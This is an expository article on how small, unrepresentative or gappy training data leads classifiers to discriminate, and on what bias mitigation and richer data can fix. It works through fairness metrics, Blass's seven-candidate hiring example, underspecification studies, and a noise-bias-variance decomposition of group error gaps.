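# How small or unrepresentative training data makes classifiers discriminate, and what bias mitigation can do about it

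## What a classifier learns from data and what counts as discrimination

A classifier is a rule that assigns each case to a category, such as "interview" or "reject". A computer derives the rule from past cases with known outcomes, and an organisation then applies it to new people. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) gives the typical uses: employers select job applicants, banks decide who gets credit, and public bodies settle claims for housing assistance or unemployment benefits.

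When a classifier learns from few past cases, or from cases that leave out some people or some combinations of traits, many different rules fit the data equally well, and some of those rules treat women, ethnic minorities or other protected groups worse. Some people think engineers can correct a discriminatory classifier with technical adjustments, while others think no adjustment can make up for information missing from the data.

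### Learning from examples

Each past case reaches the computer as a list of features, meaning the facts known about the person, together with a label, the outcome that the rule should predict. For a lender the features might be income and credit history, and the label whether the borrower repaid. Training is a search through candidate rules for the one with the lowest average error on the labelled examples. With n examples (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), the computer looks for the rule f that minimises

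(1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ, the loss, is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a mistake. Engineers can also make one kind of mistake cost more than another. *Classification*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, works through a lender for whom a bad loan costs six times what a good loan earns.

A rule has to work on new cases, and a low error on the training examples is little evidence that it will. A rule that memorised a thousand applicants would make no errors on them but be useless for anyone else. Engineers therefore hold back some of the examples, train on the rest and test the rule on those they held back. A rule that does well in training but badly in the test has overfitted, meaning it has picked up patterns that were only chance.

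This test cannot distinguish between rules that agree on all the available records. Suppose an employer's records hold 500 male engineers, all labelled "interview", and 500 female nurses, all labelled "reject". The rules "invite engineers" and "invite men" both make no mistakes on these records. Both also pass the test, because the held-back examples come from the same records. The rules would disagree about a female engineer, but the records contain none. Underspecification is the situation in which many rules do equally well on the available data but behave differently on other cases. Data richness is the extent to which a dataset contains the cases that distinguish the intended rule from the others. The employer's records are poor in this sense, even though they include equal numbers of men and women.

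### What an average hides

Average error weights each group by its share of the cases. Take a group that makes up 95% of cases, with an error rate of 5%, and another that makes up the other 5%, with an error rate of 40%. The overall error is

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 40% = 4.75% + 2% = 6.75%

A manager who sees only the average error rate of 6.75% cannot tell that the classifier is wrong for 40% of the smaller group. Training to minimize average error has the same weakness, because it would select this classifier over one with a 7% error rate for both groups. Cutting the larger group's error rate from 5% to 4% also improves the average as much as cutting the smaller group's from 40% to 21%.

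A rule that suits one group can fail another badly. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the same textbook, gives the example of detecting fake accounts. An unusual name is a reason for suspicion where most people share a small stock of names, but a popular name is more suspicious in a culture where unique names are normal. A rule fitted to the majority will therefore flag real people in the minority. Without some such difference between groups, a group's small size would not harm it, because more data on one group would then benefit both equally, as *Classification* points out.

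### Protected attributes and proxies

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, for which the law or a stated fairness standard forbids certain differences in treatment or outcome. The law distinguishes between the two. Unequal treatment, called disparate treatment in the United States and direct discrimination in Europe, means deciding by the attribute or a proxy for it. Unequal outcome, called disparate impact or indirect discrimination, means that an apparently neutral rule disadvantages one group more than others. An American employer can defend such a rule as a business necessity. US agencies are now moving away from the disparate impact test. The Education Department dropped it for schools in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports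 that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has sent the White House a plan to withdraw its hiring guidelines.

Deleting the protected attribute before training often fails to prevent unequal treatment, because other features, alone or in combination, can predict it. These features are called proxies. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as examples. If sex helped to predict the label, a classifier trained without it will use its proxies to learn nearly the same rule.

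Many weak proxies can together reveal a person's group. If the average of some feature differs between two equally large groups by a fifth of a standard deviation, guessing a person's group from that feature succeeds 54% of the time. With 100 such features, independent of one another within each group, the best guess is right 84% of the time, and with 400 it is right about 98% of the time. A browsing history can easily supply that many features.

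Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured how well the other features predict protected attributes such as sex and ethnicity in several standard research datasets. They used the probability that a classifier scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.93 for sex in Adult, a dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000, and 0.998 for sex in a set of chest images. It was only 0.69 for ethnicity in Compas, a dataset on reoffending, so the problem is much worse in some datasets than in others.

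Deleting the proxies as well discards useful information, because many of them are relevant to the decision. For example, the age at which somebody began programming correlates with gender, but it is also evidence of experience. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) told US regulators about Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would quit. Evolv stopped using one of its best predictors, the distance between home and work, because residential segregation makes distance correlate with race. Other companies continued to use it. Barocas and Selbst saw no obvious way to decide how strong such a correlation must be before it becomes worrying.

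### Three measures of fairness

Deciding whether a classifier discriminates takes a measure, and the common ones can disagree about the same decisions. Here is an invented employer with 120 applicants:

| Group | Qualified applicants | Qualified and invited | Unqualified applicants | Unqualified and invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 50 | 45 | 50 | 5 |
| Small | 10 | 6 | 10 | 4 |

In the formulas, A is the group, Y = 1 means the person is qualified, and Ŷ = 1 means the classifier's decision is "invite".

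Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = large) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = small)

The employer invites 50 of 100 people in the large group and 10 of 20 in the small one. Both rates are 50%, so demographic parity holds.

Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so that qualified people have the same chance whatever their group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = large) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = small)

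Here the rates are 45 in 50 (90%) and 6 in 10 (60%), so equal opportunity fails by 30 percentage points. Researchers usually report this gap, and a gap of zero means parity.

Equalized odds also requires both groups to have the same false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), where a false positive is a mistake in the applicant's favour. The rate is 10% in the large group and 40% in the small one, so the classifier fails this condition too.

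Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds because demographic parity allows an employer to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as this one does. They warned that this can happen when there is little or no training data on a group. It can also reinforce itself, because the small group's recruits include more unqualified people, they do worse in the job, and their poor record becomes the next round of training data.

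Their other objection concerns groups with different qualification rates. Suppose that half of the large group is qualified but only a quarter of the small group is, and that the classifier invites 90% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified in both. This satisfies equalized odds, but the employer invites 50% of the large group and 30% of the small one, which violates demographic parity. Even a classifier that made no errors would violate it here. *Classification* proves that when the groups' qualification rates differ, a classifier whose decisions carry any information about who is qualified cannot satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds.

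Demographic parity does have one real advantage. It makes no use of the labels, so it still works where nobody trusts them.

All three measures are unreliable for small groups. If a group has only ten qualified people, changing one decision about them moves its true positive rate by ten percentage points. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, found that standard audits often report violations in small groups where there is only noise. The problem is worst for intersectional groups, such as older women of one ethnicity, because each added attribute makes the group smaller.

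### Four defects of data

People who blame a discriminatory classifier on "bad data" may mean any of four things, and each needs a different repair.

A classifier can discriminate because its training data contains too few examples of a group. If an engineer randomly samples a thousand people from a population, about ten will belong to a group that makes up 1% of it. The sample is representative, meaning that its proportions match the population's (some writers use the word more loosely). But it lacks coverage, which means having at least a set number of examples of each relevant group or combination of traits, whatever its share of the population. An employer's records can be even more lopsided, because the employer may have turned members of the group away in the past. Barocas and Selbst describe a firm whose few excellent older employees have different credentials from its many excellent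 younger ones. A classifier trained on the firm's records will mostly reward the younger employees' credentials. The remedy is to add more members of the underrepresented group to the training data, which raises the group's subgroup allocation, or share of the data.

Missing combinations of traits are harder to notice because a head count by group does not reveal them. The employer with the engineers and nurses had 500 men and 500 women. A handful of additional female engineers would have helped in a way that another thousand male engineers would not. Some gaps like this are unavoidable because the number of possible combinations grows so quickly with each added feature. Twenty yes-or-no features allow more than a million profiles, and few datasets about people have a million rows. The rule has to extrapolate across the gaps, which raises a question of discrimination when the gaps line up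 with a protected attribute.

Label bias means that the recorded outcomes are systematically wrong for one group. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications, using its earlier admission decisions as examples. The people who made those decisions were apparently biased against women and people with an immigrant background. The program reproduced this bias, and more records of the same kind would not have corrected it.

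Label bias also distorts the measures of discrimination. In the table, the classifier rejected four qualified people in the small group. If the records wrongly listed those four as unqualified, the group would appear to have only six qualified members, all of them invited. Its measured true positive rate would rise from 60% to 100%, and an auditor would conclude that the classifier favours the group.

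Labels can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. If an employer defines a good employee as one who is rarely late, and people with an immigrant background tend to live further from work, accurate lateness records will count against them even when they do the job better.

The last defect is missing variables, meaning that the features leave out information needed to judge some people properly. Barocas and Selbst give the example of employers who put enormous weight on the reputation of an applicant's university. That reputation may reveal little about skill, and members of some protected groups graduate from famous universities at lower rates. Able people in those groups then look the same on paper as everyone else without a famous degree. Collecting the same few facts about more applicants doesn't fix this. The employer has to learn something new about them, such as how they perform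 on a sample of the work, and may decide that this costs too much.

### Where mitigation can act

Bias mitigation means changing the training data (pre-processing), the training procedure (in-processing) or the trained classifier's scores or decisions (post-processing) to reduce differences between groups. Engineers often can't choose freely among the three. For example, a company that buys a finished classifier from a vendor can usually change only the outputs.

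## The argument that mitigation cannot make up for poor data

Engineers can reweight the training records, penalise unfair rules during training or adjust a finished classifier's scores, but these methods all use existing data, and none adds facts about people whom the data leaves out. Blass (2019) concluded from this limit in *Algorithmic Advertising Discrimination* that if the data is too poor, engineers may be unable to prevent discrimination whatever they do.

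Blass, then a student of both law and computer science at Northwestern University, was writing about job ads on Facebook, which uses machine learning to decide who sees each ad. In March 2019 Facebook had settled several lawsuits by agreeing to stop advertisers from targeting job, housing and credit ads by protected attributes or obvious proxies. Blass doubted that this would be enough, because a combination of features can reveal what no single feature does. Being between 18 and 22 is no evidence of a person's sex, and living near Smith College, a women's college in a mixed Massachusetts town, is weak evidence at best, but the two together may be strong evidence. Later tests supported this doubt. According to Upturn's *discriminations digital frontier*, a summary of the research group's work, removing demographic features from the inputs of Facebook's "Special Audiences" targeting tool could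 fail to prevent biased audiences.

### From many rules to one

Blass's argument concerns neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by numerical weights. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce errors on the labelled examples. Many different settings of the weights give the same answers on those examples, just as many curves pass through the same few points on a graph. The curves may nearly coincide near those points but differ greatly elsewhere.

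Training returns only one of these rules, and engineers cannot easily find out which, because the weights are just numbers and no single unit in the network stands for "sex", even if the network's decisions depend on it. Engineers therefore judge the rule by its performance on the data they hold. A discriminatory rule can perform well on that data, as it did on the records of male engineers and female nurses.

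Blass uses "bias mitigation" to mean one in-processing technique, which rewards a network for predicting the outcome and penalises it when a protected attribute is predictable too. This excludes some discriminatory rules, and Blass considers it an important improvement on ordinary training. But it doesn't show which of the remaining rules the network has learned. The learned rule could still depend on an accident of the data, or on a protected attribute that the engineers forgot to list. A richer dataset helps differently, because fewer rules fit it.

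If two rules give the same output on every available record, any fairness measure calculated from those outputs, such as demographic parity or equal opportunity, has the same value for both. A mitigation method that relies on such a measure cannot distinguish between them, even if one would treat women far worse after deployment.

### Three obstacles to mitigation

Blass also gave three practical reasons why companies might not use mitigation or might not succeed with it.

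Bias mitigation lengthens training, may make the classifier less accurate, and adds to the computing bill with each additional protected attribute. Companies may therefore avoid it unless ethics or the law compels them. Blass noted that computing costs were already falling, so the expense was never likely to be a permanent obstacle.

Blass also cautioned that the technique was new and might have undiscovered faults. In theory, a network could learn to use a protected attribute in a way that hides its use. Blass gave no example of this, and presented it as a reason for caution about a promising method.

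Blass thought the greatest obstacle was that engineers need to know the protected attribute to train a network not to use it. Facebook's users were used to sharing private information, but mortgage applicants might object if a bank asked for their race, religion and sexual orientation. They might not believe the bank wanted the answers in order to avoid discrimination.

This last obstacle is also a shortage of data, but fixing it would not fix the shortage in the main argument, or vice versa. A bank could have millions of varied records with no column for ethnicity, or it could record ethnicity in full but have hardly any records from some groups.

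### Seven job candidates

To show how a wrong rule can fit, Blass invented a company that trains a network to choose candidates for interview. The records show whether each candidate has an advanced degree, work experience and a strong reference, and the intended rule is to interview anyone with at least two of the three:

| Candidate | Qualifications held | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Degree and experience | Interviewed |
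| 2 | Degree only | Rejected |
| 3 | Experience and reference | Interviewed |
| 4 | All three | Interviewed |
| 5 | Reference only | Rejected |
| 6 | None | Rejected |
| 7 | Experience and reference | Interviewed |

Three yes-or-no qualifications make eight combinations. Candidates 3 and 7 are alike, so the table contains six of the eight. Nobody has a degree and a reference without work experience, and nobody has work experience and nothing else. A rule can treat each missing combination either way without making an error on the table, so 2 × 2 = 4 rules fit:

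| Rule for giving an interview | Degree and reference, no experience | Experience and nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more qualifications | Interview | Reject |
| Work experience alone decides | Reject | Interview |
| Work experience, or a degree and a reference together | Interview | Interview |
| Work experience and at least one other qualification | Reject | Reject |

Blass discussed only the first two rules and pointed out that one candidate with either missing combination would have excluded the work-experience rule. That is correct, but after adding one such candidate, two rules would still fit the data, one of them wrong. The data would need to include both missing combinations for only the intended rule to fit.

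Blass expected a network to learn the easiest rule, which is to rely on work experience, because that feature alone matches the outcome perfectly. A support vector machine, which is a standard method, does exactly this. It finds the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. If having a qualification counts as 1 and lacking it as 0, each candidate is a corner of a cube. Candidates 1 and 2 differ only in work experience, so their corners are one unit apart, and no boundary between them can be more than half a unit from both. The only boundary that reaches half a unit separates candidates by work experience alone, so the method learns the wrong rule even though it classifies every candidate in the table correctly.

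### When sex matches the outcome

Blass remarked that most of the interviewed candidates might, by chance, be men and most of the others women. In the extreme case, all four interviewed candidates are men and the other three are women.

If each candidate's sex were a coin toss, the chance that it matched the outcomes perfectly, in one direction or the other, would be 2 × (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 64. But among 100 irrelevant yes-or-no features, independent of one another, the chance of at least one perfect match is 79%. More records soon remove such coincidences, but not patterns that come from past discrimination or unequal opportunities. Blass conceded that a large dataset would not necessarily solve that separate problem.

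If the company's records include sex, six of the 16 possible combinations of attributes occur in them. A rule can assign either outcome to each of the other ten, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules fit the records, and only four of them ignore sex. A support vector machine now gives being a man the same weight as having work experience, and no weight to degrees or references.

Deleting the sex column brings the number of rules back to four. But all four, including the intended one, invite every man in the table and reject every woman. The intended rule would therefore fail a test of whether decisions reveal sex, as would the other three.

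Demographic parity makes matters worse. Suppose the company invites a of the four men and b of the three women. Equal rates require

a/4 = b/3, or 3a = 4b

The only whole-number solutions are a = b = 0 and a = 4, b = 3, so the company must reject everybody or invite everybody. Rejecting everybody makes four errors and inviting everybody makes three, so exact parity requires at least three errors in seven. Random decisions don't lower this minimum on average. If men and women have the same probability p of an invitation, the expected number of errors is 4(1 − p) + 3p = 4 − p, which is at least three since p is at most 1.

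The company could narrow the gap without closing it. Inviting all the men and one woman reduces the gap from 100 percentage points to 67 but adds one error, and inviting a second woman reduces it to 33 but adds another. Inviting either woman breaks the intended rule, because none of the three women has more than one qualification.

Equal opportunity cannot be calculated because there are no women among the interviewed candidates, which makes the women's true positive rate 0/0. Equalized odds also requires the men's false positive rate, which cannbe calculated because there are no rejected men.

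The technique that Blass described also fails on these records, because anything that predicts the outcome also predicts sex. Training therefore rewards and penalizes the network for the same thing.

### Two more records

A larger dataset adds two candidates. Candidate 8 is a woman with a degree and a reference but no work experience, and the company interviewed her. Candidate 9 is a man with only work experience, and the company rejected him. All eight combinations of qualifications now occur, and "two or more qualifications" is the only rule based on qualifications that fits the data.

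The fairness measures for this rule are:

| Measure | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share invited | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| True positive rate | 4 of 4 (100%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| False positive rate | 0 of 1 (0%) | 0 of 3 (0%) |

The company can now calculate equal opportunity, and the intended rule satisfies both it and equalized odds. Better data made it possible to identify the intended rule, but the rates at which that rule invites men and women still differ by 55 percentage points, because fewer of the women have two qualifications. If the company had to meet demographic parity, it would need mitigation or different criteria.

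The women's true positive rate depends on one person, so it can only be 0% or 100%. Also, every man in the nine records has work experience and no woman does, so sex can replace experience in the rule. For example, the rule "invite anyone with at least two of these: a degree, a reference, being a man" makes no errors on the nine records and satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds there. Yet it would reject a woman with a degree and work experience, and invite a man with only a degree.

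The two new records therefore identify the intended rule only if sex is left out of the data. With sex included, eight of the 16 possible combinations occur in the data, and 2⁸ = 256 rules fit. All but one of these rules treat some men and women with identical qualifications differently. To rule out those 255 using data alone, the company would need at least one man and one woman with each combination of qualifications. Deleting the sex column solves the problem in this small example, but in a real dataset a close proxy for sex could have the same effect as sex itself.

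The example supports Blass's claim that a few well-chosen records can achieve what mitigation cannot. It also shows how easily a dataset can seem complete when it isn't, since checking the three qualifications would have revealed no gaps.

### Related work and evidence from trained models

Barocas and Selbst (2016) connected discrimination with poor data before Blass did. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* concluded that a solution would require rethinking what "discrimination" and "fairness" mean, in addition to best efforts to remove prejudice and bias. In their testimony to US regulators, Barocas and Selbst divided discriminatory models into those that are "not good enough" and those that are "too good". A model is not good enough if, for example, it wrongly rejects someone because the records contain few people like her. A model is too good if it accurately predicts a trait that the employer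 legitimately wants but that is unevenly distributed between groups.

Blass's argument applies mainly to models that are not good enough. If a model is too good, richer data would make it even more accurate and might not narrow the gap between groups. The 55-point gap in the example is a gap of this kind.

Barocas and Selbst had evidence that better information can help. Some companies' tools had used new sources of public data to find skilled people whom employers overlooked because they lacked the usual credentials, and had made workforces more diverse. But these tools supplied missing variables rather than missing combinations of traits. Blass added to their account by explaining that careful engineers could miss the problem because the discriminatory rule and the intended one perform equally well on everything the engineers can test.

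A table of seven invented candidates shows that this can happen, but is little evidence of how often it does. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) looked for the problem in working models.

Underspecification means that a good rule fits the training data just as well as a bad one, so chance may determine which one the classifier learns. This differs from cases where the data favours the bad rule. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions that they judged cancerous, and a network trained on the photographs relied heavily on the ink. Because the marks reflected the doctors' judgement, using them improved accuracy on those photographs, and any well-trained network would tend to acquire the same fault.

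To detect this, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the starting weights. They confirmed that the resulting models were about equally accurate, then ran tests designed to reveal differences between them.

The clearest result concerning protected attributes came from BERT, a tiny language model by current standards. The researchers trained five copies from scratch, then trained each in 20 separate runs to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 resulting models agreed closely with human judgements, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then compared sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with versions about a man or a woman, to measure how closely each model's associations between sex and occupation followed the actual share of women in each job. This correlation ranged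 from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, it ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, while accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%. In both tasks, a model's accuracy was a poor guide to how strongly it associated jobs with one sex.

The medical evidence is more mixed. Ten versions of a network for diagnosing skin conditions varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall. For one type the variation was larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), but for another it was consistent with chance, and the researchers called the results exploratory. They also built 1,000 genetic scores for predicting pressure inside the eye, using data from mostly British people. The scores used different genetic variants that were nearly interchangeable in the British data, and they performed about equally well on other British people. Their performance varied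 far more on people the study classed as "non-British", and a score's rank in one population barely predicted its rank in the other (a correlation of 0.135).

These results support Blass's claim that accuracy on the available data does not settle important aspects of a model's behaviour. They also show a weakness in the argument against mitigation. The BERT models with weak gender associations were about as accurate as those with strong ones, so an engineer with the right test could have chosen a better model without collecting more training data. Mitigation is harder in the seven-candidate table, because the four rules agree on every record. But real models with the same average accuracy often disagree about individual cases, and mitigation can use those disagreements to choose between them.

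### What guides learning besides data

The argument assumes, without stating it, that nothing but the data guides learning. If that were true, the seven records would be no help with the two missing combinations. Someone who considered all four rules equally likely could only guess whether to interview a candidate with a degree and a reference but no experience, and would be right half the time. Blass cites the "no free lunch" theorems, which generalise this point by showing that no learning method outperforms all others across all possible problems.

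But employers don't face all possible problems. Their knowledge of the jobs they are filling can exclude rules that the data allows. Suppose the company knows that the three qualifications are equally valuable, so only their number matters. The original seven candidates include people with every number of qualifications from zero to three. The company rejected everyone with zero or one and interviewed everyone with two or three, so only the intended rule remains. This requires no new records, even if all the interviewed candidates are men.

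Knowing that sex is irrelevant to the job reduces the 1,024 rules to four, but three of those are still wrong. Other true assumptions can be less useful. If the company knew only that an extra qualification never counts against a candidate, it could not exclude any of the four, because they all satisfy that assumption.

Blass describes a richer dataset as the best way to reduce the problem in the main text, but writes in a footnote that the most effective way is careful engineering that builds in sensible assumptions about the subject. Blass does not pursue this point, arguing that the problem persists even when engineers are diligent. That dismissal is too quick, because the case against mitigation depends on how much such assumptions can achieve.

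In some fields, outside evidence can do a good deal to make up for limited data. Early in an epidemic, the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Epidemiologists can estimate this growth rate from early case counts, but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.5 with D = 5 and β = 0.4 with D = 10 both give a rate of 0.3 per day, but in the standard model about 23% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 40% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues note that epidemiologists resolve such ambiguities with outside evidence, such as studies of how long patients remain infectious.

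Engineers who know that a feature is misleading can also remove it. D'Amour and colleagues studied a network that predicted kidney injury from hospital records and was sensitive to the time of day, which partly reflected when staff ordered blood tests. A version trained without the time was equally accurate. They argue that when underspecification is the main difficulty, adding a sensible constraint should not reduce accuracy on data like the training data.

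*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) uses the term "underspecification gap" for the difference between the information in a dataset and the information the task requires. If every bird in a set of photographs appears in a natural setting and every car in a city, a network can learn to recognise either the object or the background. A person knows that the label refers to the object. More photographs of the same kind would not give the network this information, but photographs of birds in cities would. The information needed also depends on the task. For example, colour may matter more than shape for recognising traffic signs.

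Teney and colleagues also found a way to expose the gap before deployment. They trained several models together and penalised them for relying on the same features. In a test where the models answered questions about pictures, three of them gave the same answers on most of the available data while relying on different parts of the images. This weakens Blass's claim that engineers cannot discover the problem until they deploy a system. Engineers still need expert knowledge or a different set of test data to choose which model to use.

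The argument is therefore sound only where neither the data nor reliable outside knowledge can distinguish between the rules, which may be common in hiring. Nobody has a theory of good employees as dependable as the theory of epidemics. If the job in Blass's example really did require work experience, assuming that all qualifications count equally would lead to the wrong rule, and the error would not show in the seven records. An employer's beliefs about who does well may also come from the same history as the biased records. A manager convinced that experience is essential would choose the rule "work experience alone decides", which would reject the woman with a degree and a reference.

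## Which part of a group's errors more data can remove

An employer who follows Blass's advice to enrich its data still has to decide what to collect, because more records of the same kind reduce some errors but not others. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, showed how to tell these errors apart by splitting each group's error rate into noise, bias and variance. They argued that engineers should find out which of these causes a gap between groups before constraining a classifier to be fair.

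Discrimination here means a gap in errors between groups. The error can be the overall error rate, the false positive rate or the false negative rate, which is the share of qualified people whom the classifier rejects. When the model predicts a number, such as a rating, the error is the average squared error. Equal false negative rates across groups satisfy the fairness criterion called equal opportunity. The analysis does not cover demographic parity because that criterion does not depend on errors.

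### Noise, bias and variance

If a company trained the same type of classifier many times, each time on a new random sample of the same size, the resulting classifiers would disagree about some applicants.

Noise is the error that would remain if the company always made the best possible decision from the recorded features. Two applicants with identical records can have different outcomes, and no rule that uses only those records can predict both correctly.

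Bias, in this statistical sense, is the error that arises when most of the trained classifiers do not make the best possible decision. This typically happens when the model is too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a curve.

Variance is the error that arises when individual classifiers trained on different samples depart from the majority prediction. It tends to be large when examples are few and the model is flexible, because the model then learns chance patterns in its sample. D'Amour and colleagues found a similar instability in BERT when they varied the random seed but kept the data the same.

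Writing N, B and V for the three parts, the error of group a is

error(a) = N(a) + B(a) + V(a)

and the gap between groups 0 and 1 is

Γ = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

The remedy is more examples if the groups differ mainly in variance, a more flexible model if they differ in bias, and new variables if they differ in noise. These differences can also cancel out. A group with more noise but less variance than another may have the same error rate now, and more examples would then create a gap between their error rates.

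Engineers can also reduce variance without new data, for example by using a simpler model. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports variance so large that some people's classifications were effectively arbitrary. Its remedy is to combine many models and make no decision when their predictions differ too much, so someone else has to decide those cases.

The three parts add up exactly for squared errors. For error rates, Chen and colleagues had to give noise and variance weights that depend on the classifier. Take applicants for whom the best decision is wrong 10% of the time, and suppose that 80% of the trained classifiers reach that decision. The error rate is

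0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

and not 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, because a classifier that departs from the best decision is sometimes right by luck. Enough data to make all the classifiers agree on the best decision would therefore cut the error by 0.16, not 0.2. Where the majority is wrong, more data can even do harm by bringing the dissenting classifiers, which were right, into line.

### What remains when the data is unlimited

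Here is an invented case in which the parts simply add up:

| | Noise | Bias | Variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Group B | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Difference | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

As the company collects more examples of both groups, both variances approach zero and the errors approach 0.15 and 0.17. More examples can therefore remove at most 0.10 of the 0.12 gap. A more flexible model could lower both groups' errors, but it would not narrow the gap if it removed the same bias from each. To remove the remaining 0.02, the company has to learn something new about the people in group B.

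The company could equalize the two groups' errors sooner by collecting examples of group B alone. Once group B's variance falls to 0.03, both groups have an error of 0.20. But this works only because group A still has errors that more data would remove. If the company then collected more examples of group A, the gap would reopen.

Chen and colleagues stated the general result as Proposition 1. When noise differs between two groups, no classifier can have equal expected errors in both unless it uses additional information or has more bias or variance than the best possible classifier. Equal errors in the example would require

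N(B) − N(A) = (B(A) − B(B)) + (V(A) − V(B))

The left side of the equation is 0.02. The best possible classifier has no bias or variance, so its right side is zero and the equation fails. A classifier that satisfies the equation must therefore make avoidable errors on at least one group. With the existing features, the lowest error the two groups can share is 0.12, which raises group A's error by 0.02 and leaves group B's unchanged. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) call this "leveling down" in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* and consider it especially undesirable in health care.

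Chen and colleagues' objection to mitigation is narrower than Blass's. Mitigation can equalise error rates between groups, but when noise causes the gap, it does so by adding mistakes. They accept those added mistakes only if the classifier is already close to the best possible one and nobody can measure any more variables.

### Predicting the value of more examples

A company can estimate how much of its own gap is variance before it pays for new data. It trains classifiers on random subsets of the records it has, from small to large, and measures each group's error on the records it held back. Such errors usually fall along a curve of the form

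error(n) = α × n^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of examples from the group, β determines how fast the error falls, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. That remainder consists of noise and any bias that more data does not cure. The company fits one curve to each group and extends both to larger values of n.

The returns from adding data diminish quickly. If β is 0.5 in both groups, four times as much data halves the variance. In the invented example, quadrupling the data for both groups would reduce the gap from 0.12 to 0.07, and a hundred times as much data would still leave a gap of 0.03.

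Chen and colleagues also proved that two such curves can cross twice, so a gap that is shrinking now may grow later. Using simulated data with a known δ, they showed that δ is hard to estimate because the falling part of the curve dominates at realistic sample sizes. Later scaling laws separate the effect of the number of examples from a group from the effect of the whole dataset's size. Finding the minimum number of examples that any method needs requires a mathematical proof.

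### Income, intensive care and book reviews

For income they used Adult, with 32,561 people and 105 features after conversion. They trained a random forest, which is a set of decision trees that vote, to predict who earned more than $50,000, and left sex out of the features. The gaps at full size come from their error rates, and the last column from their fitted curves:

| | Men | Women | Gap | Predicted gap with unlimited data |
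|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 0.388 | 0.448 | 0.060 | 0.04 |
| False positive rate | 0.111 | 0.033 | 0.078 | 0.08 |

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 training examples cut the gap in false negatives by 40%. Unlimited data would remove about a third of the remaining gap, but the gap in false positives would not change. These figures are rough because the margin of error on the women's false negative rate (±0.064) is larger than the gap in false negatives.

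Noise might explain part of what remains. Comparing each person with the most similar people in the data gave a noise estimate between 0.10 and 0.19 for men and between 0.04 and 0.07 for women. Another method gave an upper limit of 0.04 for men, which contradicts the first estimate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that noise is hard to estimate when there are many features.

To find out where new variables would help most, they divided people into clusters and compared error rates within each. Among executives and managers, who made up 12% of the sample, the classifier missed 41.2% of the high-earning women and 15.7% of the high-earning men. In all other occupations, the rates were 54.3% for women and 46.1% for men. One possible reason is that the recorded features explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, dividing managerial jobs into finer categories might help.

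The intensive-care experiment used the notes that staff at a Boston hospital wrote about 25,879 adult patients during their first 48 hours. A logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features, used the words in the notes to predict which patients would die in hospital. Group size was a poor guide to accuracy. The model had the lowest error for Hispanic patients, who made up about 3% of the total, compared with 71% for White patients. Hispanic and Black patients died at similar rates (10.3% and 10.9%), but the model's error rates for the two groups were very different. More training data narrowed some of the gaps between groups.

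Chen and colleagues formed clusters with a topic model, a program that finds words that tend to occur together. Among patients whose notes concerned cancer, the error rate ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for those recorded as "Other". The learning curves suggested that more notes would not reduce these errors for every group, so the researchers recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories, though they did not test whether this would work.

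In the last experiment, a random forest predicted the ratings in 13,244 book reviews from their text. Only 18% of the reviews concerned books by women, and the average squared error was 0.358 for those and 0.224 for the rest. The fitted curves levelled off at 0.0013 and 0.0011, which would mean that the gap contained almost no noise. Those limits are hard to believe, because they imply that the text reveals the number of stars almost perfectly. Changing the mix of reviews gave stronger evidence that more data can remove the gap. Using a linear model, the researchers kept 1,939 reviews of books by men and increased the number for books by women from a tenth of that to the same number. The error for books by women started above the error for books by men and fell far below it.

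Chen and colleagues concluded that more samples are often enough to improve fairness. Their experiments support this for false negatives in the income data and for book reviews, but much less for false positives or for cancer patients. In every case they simulated collecting more data by holding back records they already had, so the "new" data matched the old more closely than data from elsewhere would.

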